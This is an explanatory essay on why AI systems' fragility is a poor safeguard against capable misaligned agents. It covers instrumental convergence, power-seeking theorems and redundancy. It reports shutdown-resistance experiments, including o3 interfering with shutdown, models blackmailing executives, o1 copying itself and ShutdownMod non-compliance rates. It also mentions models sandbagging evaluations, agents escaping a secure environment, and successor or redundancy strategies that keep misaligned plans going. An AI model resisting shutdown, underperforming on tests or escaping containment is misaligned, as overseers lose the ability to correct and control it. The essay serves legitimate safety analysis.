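# Why fragility is an unreliable safety margin against capable misaligned AI systems

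## What it means to rely on fragility for safety

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues something that its developers or operators did not intend. Much AI safety research examines whether a highly capable misaligned system could, for example, hide its actions, or copy itself to other computers and keep running after people try to shut it down. AI systems are fragile, in that they tend to stop working, or to work incorrectly, under ordinary faults or unfamiliar conditions. People often treat this fragility as a safety margin, expecting a misaligned system to break down before it can do serious or lasting harm.

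The systems at issue are mostly AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human oversight. The simplest way to rely on fragility is to expect the agent to crash. Software degrades when it runs for a long time. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, list the usual causes under the name "software aging": memory and file locks that a program never releases, corrupted data, and rounding errors that build up until the program slows down or stops.

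Another way to rely on fragility is to assume that the agent will keep running but make too many mistakes to succeed at long tasks. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the plan. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 500 steps, it is below 1%.

The last version of the argument is that AI systems run on machines that need electricity, spare parts and people to fit them, so a system that turned against people would lose the labour that keeps it running.

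Each of these expectations can be right or wrong independently of the others. An automatic restart can recover an agent from a crash but won't correct its misreading of a task, and even an agent that never makes mistakes will stop if it loses power.

### Faults, errors and failures

"It broke" can mean several things, and the differences matter for safety. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. For example, a pop-up advertisement might cover the page while an agent is booking a hotel room. The pop-up is a fault, the agent's mistaken record that the booking went through is an error, and the traveller who arrives to find no room experiences the failure.

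A fault may lie dormant for years without causing an error because nothing activates it. An error may never lead to a failure, because the program overwrites the bad value or a spare copy holds the right one. A long list of an AI system's faults therefore does not show how often it fails, and much of reliability engineering consists of keeping faults from causing failures.

Whether a misaligned system has failed also depends on whether it is judged by what its operator wanted or by the unintended goal it pursues. An agent that skilfully moves money into an account its operator never approved has failed its operator but served the unintended goal. Fragility protects people only when it disrupts the pursuit of that goal. It can also make an agent more dangerous, for example by causing it to lose track of its safety instructions halfway through a task.

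Three kinds of trouble tend to go under the one word "fragile". A crash ends the system's activity, usually in plain view. Brittleness is the tendency to perform well on familiar inputs and fail badly on slightly different ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give the example of AI models whose accuracy on mathematics problems drops significantly when someone inserts irrelevant information into the question. A brittle agent does not stop, though, and it works as well as before once conditions are familiar again. A silent failure produces wrong results without any sign that something is wrong, as when a chatbot supplies a lawyer with a court case that does not exist. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an "unsignaled" failure. They keep "silent" for a system that delivers nothing at all, which for safety purposes is nearly the opposite.)

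Only the crash looks much like containment. Engineers build some systems to fail harmlessly, and the same taxonomy names two kinds. A system is fail-silent if its failures, to an acceptable extent, leave it delivering nothing, and fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Designers have to specify these properties and build for them, so frequent failure is not evidence of either. For example, a car whose brakes often fail is fragile but not fail-safe.

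### What makes a safety margin dependable

A safety margin is the difference between the load people expect a safeguard to meet and the load at which it fails. If the heaviest lorry on a bridge weighs 20 tonnes and the bridge fails at 60, the margin is 40 tonnes. Drivers can rely on that margin mainly for reasons other than its size.

Engineers measure a safety margin before they rely on it. For a bridge, they calculate the strength of the girders, test samples of the steel until they break, and find out how much the traffic weighs. A bridge of unknown strength may well hold, but nobody knows how much weight it can safely carry. Avižienis and colleagues apply the same standard to computers when they define dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", and a run of good luck is a poor justification.

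The margin must also not shrink as the hazard grows. The bridge's margin does shrink a little, since a 30-tonne lorry uses up ten of the 40 tonnes, but the girders stay as strong as they were and a weight limit caps the load. Relying on fragility is roughly like relying on a bridge whose steel softens with every extra tonne on the lorry, because the same improvement that makes a misaligned agent more dangerous also makes it less likely to break down. In the 100-step plan above, cutting the error rate from 1% per step to 0.1% raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%. It also raises the length of plan at which the agent succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

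The hazard must also be unable to remove the margin. Traffic wears bridges out, but engineers can estimate the rate of wear and inspect for fatigue cracks, and drivers don't try to find and break the weakest girder. Avižienis and colleagues recount how specialists in computer dependability realised that nonmalicious faults were only part of their problem. Their taxonomy separates natural faults, such as hardware wearing out, from faults that somebody introduces to change how a system works. Engineers can learn little about these deliberate faults from an estimate of how often natural ones occur.

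Relying on fragility for safety means counting on a misaligned agent's breakdowns to keep it from doing harm. The standard ways to make a computer dependable are to prevent, tolerate, remove and forecast faults. Applying any of these to a misaligned agent reduces the safety margin. A capable enough agent might apply them to itself, and its developers have a reason to do so anyway, since customers want agents that finish their work.

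### The International AI Safety Report on autonomy and persistence

The assumption that present systems are too unreliable to escape control appears in careful official writing as well as in casual argument. More than 100 experts helped produce the *International AI Safety Report*, and its advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The second edition, published in February 2026, has a chapter on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Two of the chapter's headings are "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible" and "Persistence has only been demonstrated in certain laboratory settings".

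Bengio and colleagues write that current agents "reliably fail on longer tasks". The agents lose track of their progress and often fail when they meet an unexpected obstacle. They also note that a simple pop-up advertisement can derail an entire task. The main figures come from software development, where researchers rate a task by how long it takes a human professional. The most capable agents succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of just over two hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 25 minutes.

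Persistence, in the second heading, means the ability to keep operating despite attempts at shutdown, for instance by copying code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new hardware. There is less evidence that models can do this. They could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. But in at least one laboratory study, a model copied what the experimenters had presented as its own code and weights to new servers when it had the opportunity. The chapter also charts tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In those tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power and unevenly on the other parts of replication. Both models were about a year old or older when the report came out.

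Bengio and colleagues write that current systems do not pose an immediate risk of loss of control because they lack the ability, but they do not recommend fragility as a safeguard. They warn that systems are gaining this ability. They report that the length of task that agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that if this continued, agents would manage software tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030. Bengio and colleagues consider the gap between the laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence large, and are uncertain how long it will take to close.

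The report also gives reasons to doubt the measurement itself. Tests in controlled settings often overstate how useful an AI system is in practice, which would make real agents more fragile than their scores suggest. But some models scored lower than usual on tests of ability when experimenters told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. If a model can deliberately underperform, as a bridge in a load test cannot, a low score may not mean the model is weak, and engineers can't read the safety margin directly from the test.

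### Later assessments

The evidence in the February report dates from before December 2025, which is old for this field. In 2025 its organisers started publishing shorter Key Updates between editions because, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a single annual report could not keep up. But both Key Updates came out before the February report, on 15 October and 25 November 2025, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2025). No further update appears to have followed, so newer evidence has to come from other bodies.

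The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) still lists unreliability and difficulty with complex multi-step projects among AI's limitations. It estimates that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, and that agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. It also finds that we lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

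At such rates, even a large margin could run out within four years. If a harmful plan requires a month of skilled work, about 160 hours, then agents that succeed half the time on two-hour tasks leave a safety factor of 80, compared with the bridge's factor of three. That margin would be gone in about 44 months if the length of task they can complete doubles every seven months, and in about 25 months if it doubles every four. The 160 hours is an assumption, and so is treating software tasks as a fair proxy for the plan. Experts do not agree on which abilities a loss of control would require, or how much of each, so the upper end of the margin has no agreed value.

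In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control". Its source for this is the *International AI Safety Report*, so the statement adds no newer evidence. By then, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter had reported that agents at OpenAI got out of a supposedly secure internal environment in July and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) followed up the story in *AISN #79*.

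Uuk, Koivula and colleagues published the most systematic review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), in October. They graded 19 studies on whether they measured the right thing, covered it fully and would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" and autonomous replication only "speculative", because the two available studies of replication pointed in opposite directions. These grades should not be read as reassurance, because they describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are explicitly not probabilities. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025.

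Uuk and colleagues add that realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to gather responsibly, so this margin may be impossible to measure. Nobody can responsibly release a misaligned agent to see whether it survives, in the way that bridge engineers can load a girder until it snaps.

### Why the expectation is reasonable for weak systems

This expectation is reasonable. Loss of control would require an AI system to combine several abilities, in sequence, over a long period and in the real world, and a failure at any step would stop the attempt. Bengio and colleagues report that when models did show worrying behaviour in experiments, they typically failed in basic ways or the experimenters caught them. Someone who predicted in 2024 that an agent of the day would not carry out a month-long plan against its operators had good grounds, because the chance of failure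 accumulates over many steps. An operator who sees an agent's clumsy early attempts also has time to respond.

A weak system more or less meets the conditions for a dependable margin. Researchers can test a particular model on increasingly long tasks and find the length at which it starts to fail. The model does not become more capable on its own, so the result stays valid for that model with those tools, though not for its successor or for the same model inside better software. The margin covers only harms that require a long run of correct steps, which excludes harms such as a fabricated medical answer, where a single error is enough. Within those limits, the margin holds because a weak system can do little to prevent its own breakdowns, even if preventing them would serve its goals.

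## Why a goal-directed system would try to become harder to break

A more capable system could do a good deal to prevent its own breakdowns. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-driven systems of nearly any design, with almost any goal, will tend to protect themselves from harm. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, as he pointed out in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), so it should try to keep people from turning it off.

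An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal, not for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a few instrumental goals improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His list of such goals includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and acquiring resources.

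Suppose an agent has a goal that takes time to achieve. A crash or a corrupted file during that time makes success less likely, so making such interruptions rarer or less damaging makes success more likely. An agent that can work this out has a reason to protect itself whenever it can do so without setting the goal back more than the protection helps. The agent does not have to fear death or value its own existence, and the goal does not have to be its own in any deep sense. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and use, and argues that once a system pursues such an end over a long period, certain conditions become necessary for reaching it.

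Most writing on this argument is about people switching an AI system off, but the argument is in one respect stronger for faults such as disk failures. Developers can train an agent to respect a person's decision to shut it down, whereas they have little reason to train it to accept a fault that nobody chose. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) defends a version of the shutdown argument but exempts agents that are genuinely uncertain about their objectives. Such an agent may do better to leave the off switch working, because a person who uses it may have noticed a mistake. A power cut is not evidence of a mistake, so an agent could obey every stop order from its operators and still have reason to guard against crashes.

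### What protection is worth

Protection uses resources that an agent could otherwise put toward its goal, so whether it helps depends on how much it uses. Suppose an agent has a 0.60 chance of getting through its work without protection and a 0.95 chance with it. Suppose also that protection uses a share *c* of the agent's resources, and that what the agent achieves is proportional to the resources it has left. Its expected achievement is then 0.60 of the maximum without protection and 0.95(1 − *c*) with it. The second figure is higher whenever *c* is below about 0.37, so the agent could use over a third of its resources on protection and still expect to achieve more.

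If protection raises the chance of success from *p* to *q*, it is worth spending up to 1 − *p*/*q* of the agent's resources on it. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 is worth about 5% of those resources, while going from 0.10 to 0.95 is worth 89%. A very fragile agent therefore has the most to gain from becoming reliable, which is a problem for anyone relying on its fragility for safety.

The gain depends on how well the agent's protection works, though. If its clumsy attempts only raise the chance from 0.10 to 0.12, they are worth at most 17% of its resources. Returns also diminish when the chance is already high, so raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 is worth only about 4%. By this calculation, agents would become reliable enough for their purposes but might still break down fairly often.

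### Keeping the work going rather than the process

"Self-preservation" suggests an agent that clings to its own running process. Bostrom points out that this need not matter much to software, which can move to new hardware or make exact duplicates of itself. What matters more is that something goes on pursuing the same goal. (This is why he considers keeping final goals unchanged even more basic than survival. A process that runs for ever but has switched to a different goal is no use to the original one.)

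The agent in the example above could reach 0.95 without crashing any less often, by arranging for a successor to take over when it crashes. If the successor finishes the job 87.5% of the time, the overall chance of success is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.875, or 0.95. An operator who counts crashes would still see the agent fail four times in ten, even though the chance that the plan fails has dropped from 40% to 5%. The successor could be a copy of the same model, or a later session that reads the first one's notes. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, some agents gave up their own runs for the sake of others.

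So how long a single run survives is a poor measure of how fragile a misaligned plan is. The better measure is how often the work stops with no person or system left to resume it.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the instrumental argument. It uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The paper fixes the world and examines what is optimal for most reward functions, rather than for a single one.

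*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example based on Pac-Man. Pac-Man can end up killed by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death gets the highest value in two of them, and a piece of fruit gets it in the other four. Pac-Man has to avoid the ghost to reach either fruit, so avoiding the ghost is optimal in four cases out of six. Staying alive is optimal more often because more of the possible outcomes require it. The result does not assume that Pac-Man values survival for its own sake.

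The full theorems extend this counting to much larger worlds. Any reward function can be turned into others by shuffling which states get which rewards. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, then under certain symmetry conditions at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. A shutdown state is usually a dead end, so it offers only one long-run outcome. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that policies which maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

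That first result covers only optimal agents, and real agents are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replace optimality with a weaker condition they call retargetability. Suppose that for each parameter setting that makes an agent choose death, *n* separate settings make it choose survival. Then the settings that lead to survival outnumber the others by at least *n* to one. Many ways of making decisions meet this condition, including picking an outcome at random, but always choosing death regardless of the settings does not.

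These proofs cover most possible reward functions, but developers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify good ones. Their theorems also assume a finite world that the agent can observe in full, and the shutdown result assumes an agent that values the distant future as much as the present.

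The theorems prove less about ordinary faults than about shutdown. The shutdown result concerns a state the agent can never leave, and a crash followed by a restart is not such a state. An agent that maximises average reward over unlimited time loses nothing from a temporary halt, so the theorem does not show that it would try to prevent one. Faults also occur at random, and Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness can make their symmetry conditions hard to satisfy. The theorems do support the claim that most goals favour avoiding a permanent end to the work. Whether an agent would protect itself against a particular fault still depends on the kind of trade-off described above.

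Clark cites a 2023 argument by Krakovna and Kramar that tries to describe trained systems more closely. They argue that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Like the theorems, this is a result about a theoretical model, and no experiment supports it.

### Objections to the argument

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* makes a philosophical criticism of this argument by separating the value of having something from the rationality of pursuing it. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he cares more about the time it would take. Similarly, a 0.95 chance of success is better than a 0.60 chance, but that alone doesn't show that an agent should give something up for the improvement.

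Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would favour. Between any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. When there are more options or several stages, he finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, random desires make her more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

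Clark replies that the basic point does not depend on any distribution of desires. If a goal requires a system to keep operating for some period, stopping early makes the goal less likely to be reached because of what the goal is. Clark concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it does not predict what an agent will do.

Another reason not to rely too heavily on the assumption of random desires is that training an agent for a task may well make it desire that task, a point Gallow notes but sets aside for the sake of argument. Developers train agents to finish tasks, and interruptions prevent them from finishing. This argument is weaker for a misaligned goal that does not resemble a task, but it covers the many cases in which an agent pursues a distorted version of its assignment.

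Gallow's own biases also look friendlier to robustness than to survival. His bias towards keeping present desires favours the continued pursuit of a goal, which is the part that matters for software. He measures how little an option leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. If the unprotected plan above has two possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, it scores 0.72. The protected plan, with 0.95 and 0.05, scores 0.95. With at least three options to choose from, random desires would lean somewhat towards the protected plan. (Gallow doubts that this bias favours survival as such, since a future with a disruptive new agent in it may be harder to predict than one without.)

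Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the picture of a single-minded optimiser. On his account, large language models get their goals from users' prompts, absorb many, often inconsistent, values from human writing, and choose each step because it is plausible in context rather than because it serves one overriding goal. He adds that no agent could remove every obstacle to a goal, because there are endlessly many. A paperclip factory would face hurricanes, rust, termites and software bugs, among others, and the remedies interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but creates a rust problem.

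This seems right about an agent that tries to eliminate every possible threat, but I doubt it tells us much about ordinary protection, which doesn't require identifying every threat. A spare copy of a file is useful whether lightning or a software bug destroyed the original. Human writing also contains a lot of advice to save your work, so a model that chooses plausible steps would often choose to save its work. Even if a system's goal comes from a prompt, a crash can prevent the system from achieving it.

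A better objection is that some tasks are short. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, for which any time spent on self-improvement would just delay the milk. He is right about short tasks, but an agent has a much stronger reason to protect itself when its task is long. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of crashing each hour, and a crash ruins the task. It will finish a one-hour task 99.9% of the time, so even perfect protection is worth no more than 0.1% of its resources. It will finish a 30-day task only 49% of the time, so perfect protection is worth up to 51%.

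Limited goals also weaken the incentive, though not always. Bostrom describes an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep checking that there are 32, and keep acquiring resources for further checks, as long as it had no better use for those resources. This assumes the agent gives up nothing to get them, and Bostrom accepts that agents without easy ways to gain resources may often find it not worth the effort.

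An agent that pursues only short, limited tasks has little reason to make itself robust, but the incentive grows as developers build agents for longer tasks. The incentive depends on how long the agent's actual goal lasts, and in a misaligned system that goal may outlast the task its operator assigned.

### What shutdown experiments have found

None of this shows what existing agents do. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on whether AI models resist when someone tries to stop or replace them. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews the earlier ones. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. When Anthropic tested 16 models in a fictional company, several tried to blackmail an executive who planned to shut them down. In tests by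 Apollo Research, OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself about 2% of the time after it found messages saying it would be replaced.

The researchers built these situations to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic, for instance, deliberately removed the less harmful options. Chin also reports that more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the blackmail test, so the older figures are a poor guide to current models.

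*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports a broader test. The researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents doing software work and looked at how a model responded. The recordings came from two standard sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. For each of 50 tasks or sessions from each source, they tried six kinds of request, such as one citing an emergency and one citing a nearly exhausted budget, at ten points in the recording. With seven models, this made 63,000 tests. The models could also check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

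Most of the time the models stopped. They failed to comply in 3.6% of the Terminal-Bench 2 tests, 1.4% of those built from SWE-chat and only 0.8% of those from SWE-bench Verified. The averages hide large differences between models, and in a smaller set of runs without the signature check, most models complied less often. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake stop requests in files that the agents read during their work, where the right response was to carry on. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

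| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

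Some apparent resistance is probably caution. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not verify, but when it could check the signature, it complied with every genuine request and only one fake. On Terminal-Bench 2, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check.

Caution explains only some of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In roughly a quarter of the non-compliant responses, the model prioritized the task, and in another 8% it aimed to finish work that was nearly done. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

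### What the experiments leave open

The stated reasons are mostly about the work or who sent the request, as one would expect from the instrumental argument. They are still weak evidence of motive. Another AI model sorted the responses into categories, and Biyani and colleagues warn that these labels do not establish why an agent acted as it did. On SWE-bench Verified, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

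Palisade's experiments contain a hint of something else. According to Chin, models resisted more when they learned that they would never run again. That could indicate a motive to survive. It would also make sense if what mattered was the unfinished work, since a permanent shutdown leaves no later run to complete it. Palisade's researchers suggest a plainer cause. Training on mathematics and coding mainly rewards correct final answers, and so may teach models to work around whatever stands in the way. (Training that rewarded persistence also played a part in the OpenAI incident.)

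ShutdownMod tested only goals that the agents received in their instructions. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent with a misaligned goal from training might resist more. They also point out that an agent could manipulate its operator into never asking it to stop and still count as fully compliant in their test.

The larger gap in this evidence about fragility is that all of these experiments concern a person's decision to stop or replace a model, rather than an accidental failure. An agent that obeys every genuine stop request may still save its work every few minutes and recover easily from a crash, while one that ignores such requests may lose everything the first time its machine fails. ShutdownMod could not measure this difference because it replayed recordings and blocked the commands that agents proposed, so no machine crashed and no agent had the chance to prepare for a crash.

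A more direct test would give agents a long task on an unreliable machine and let them trade some of their resources for protection. If protection would raise the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.95, an agent that weighs that gain against the resources lost should accept protection when it takes 10% of its resources and refuse it when it takes 50%. If an agent never accepted protection, however few resources it took, that would be some evidence that the instrumental argument does not yet describe real systems.

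## Redundancy, and the faults that all copies share

Redundancy means having more parts or copies than a task needs, so that some can fail without stopping the work. An agent with reason to guard against its own breakdowns, or a developer who wants to sell a dependable product, would probably start with redundancy, because copying software is much cheaper and faster than duplicating hardware. How much it helps depends on whether the copies fail for different reasons.

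### Spare copies and majority votes

The simplest form of redundancy is to keep several copies when one working copy is enough. If each copy fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, all *n* copies fail with probability *p*^*n*. Ten such copies that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times. The agent in the earlier example had a 0.60 chance of finishing its work. That chance would rise to 0.936 with three independent attempts and 0.974 with four.

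Spare copies help only if something notices that a copy has failed. After a silent failure, nothing prompts a standby to take over. Voting deals with this problem. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the result that most of them produce. (These were lectures, which appeared in print in 1956.)

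With three machines, the vote is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. If each is right with probability *r*, those chances are *r*³ and 3*r*²(1 − *r*), which add up to 3*r*² − 2*r*³. When each machine is right 90% of the time, the vote is right 97.2% of the time. But when each is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 35% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy if the machines are wrong more often than right.

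The vote counter can fail too. If it errs with probability ε and each machine errs with probability η, von Neumann's formula gives the error of the whole as ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). A vote counter that errs 1% of the time raises the error in the 90% example from 2.8% to 3.7%. If it errs more than one time in six, a long series of votes is no better than tossing a coin.

Von Neumann also found that redundancy could require many more parts. His first general construction roughly tripled the number of parts for each extra step in the longest chain of operations, so a ten-step chain would need about 59,000 times as many. He called it impractical and turned to a design that carried every signal on a bundle of parallel lines. That design had to keep shuffling the lines because his formulas hold only if errors are independent, and lines that had passed through the same part would carry the same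 errors.

### What one shared cause does

In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several copies at once. Suppose each copy still fails 10% of the time, but 5% of those failures come from a cause that affects every copy, such as a power cut at the data centre they all run in. That cause alone stops every copy 0.5% of the time, however many there are.

| Copies | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, if 5% of failures have a shared cause |
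|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.50% |

With ten copies, the independent formula understates the risk by a factor of 50 million. Copies beyond the third add almost nothing.

Still, 0.5% is a twentieth of the original failure rate, and a 99.5% chance of success is enough for a harmful plan. Shared causes protect people only if failures are common and shared causes account for a large part of them. If an agent fails 40% of the time, and half of those failures have causes that all its copies share, no number of copies can raise the chance of success above 80%.

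Physical parts tend to wear out at different times, so it is fair to assume they fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this assumption does not automatically hold for software, whose remaining faults are design mistakes. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Engineers therefore tried N-version programming, in which separate teams write separate programs for the same job and the programs vote on the result.

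### Twenty-seven programs for one job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to examine simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The 27 programs that passed an acceptance test of 200 cases then ran on a million more.

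The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, roughly ten times the 127 or so that their individual failure rates would predict if the failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Having different teachers did not prevent shared faults, since every one found in the preliminary analysis appeared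 in programs from both universities. The programmer with the most real-time experience also wrote a version containing several of the shared faults.

They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They concluded that N-version programming might deliver less reliability than the formula for independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. Their result came from one fairly small program.

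Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million cases, where about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

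Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed the failures peculiar to individual programs but not the ones many programs shared. The programs by OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the acceptance test never failed in the million cases, which suggests that a more capable programmer can avoid some shared faults that voting cannot remove.

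### How often AI models make the same mistakes

These experiments tested programs that people and agents had written. An agent's copies have more in common than those programs do, because they run on identical weights. Their behavior will still vary, since language models usually choose words partly at random and each copy may have different notes in its context. A second attempt can therefore correct a careless slip, but it is much less likely to correct a misconception that is in the weights.

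Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems and twelve models to compare how much voting improved reliability with how much it would have if failures were independent. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected under independence, raising average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91 rather than to about 0.95. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, they achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

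Using different models does not ensure independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

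Some of that agreement may come from the questions, because a very accurate model gets few ordinary questions wrong, and its remaining errors will tend to fall on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Even so, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives good reasons to expect real overlap between companies. They train on much of the same public text, sometimes start from the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. The paper treats a vendor's name as weak evidence of independence and recommends remeasuring it whenever a model changes.

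Shared faults limit how much redundancy can add, but they will not necessarily preserve the safety margin as models improve, because each copy can still become more reliable. The number of shared errors can fall even as they make up a larger proportion of all errors. If copies fail 10% of the time and 5% of those failures are shared, a shared cause stops all of them 0.5% of the time. If a later model fails 1% of the time and 30% of its failures are shared, that figure drops to 0.3%.

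### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

The best-known evidence that skill and brittleness can coexist comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Computers have beaten the best human players since 2016. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training a second program, the adversary, solely to exploit the mistakes of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

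The adversary won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. Yet amateurs could beat the adversary. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. KataGo misjudged the safety of the ring until it was too late to prevent its capture. Human experts learned to use this strategy against KataGo too.

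The attack also worked, without further training, on other superhuman Go programs. Separate teams had built them, but with similar methods, and the programs had the same blind spot. An operator who ran several of them and took a majority vote would have had little protection against the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developers had already tried one, adding ring positions to its training. The retrained program resisted the original adversary but lost to new ones that Tseng and colleagues trained. One of these still won 56% of games against a May 2024 version with a larger, oblong ring, although KataGo was searching far more than it needs to for superhuman play.

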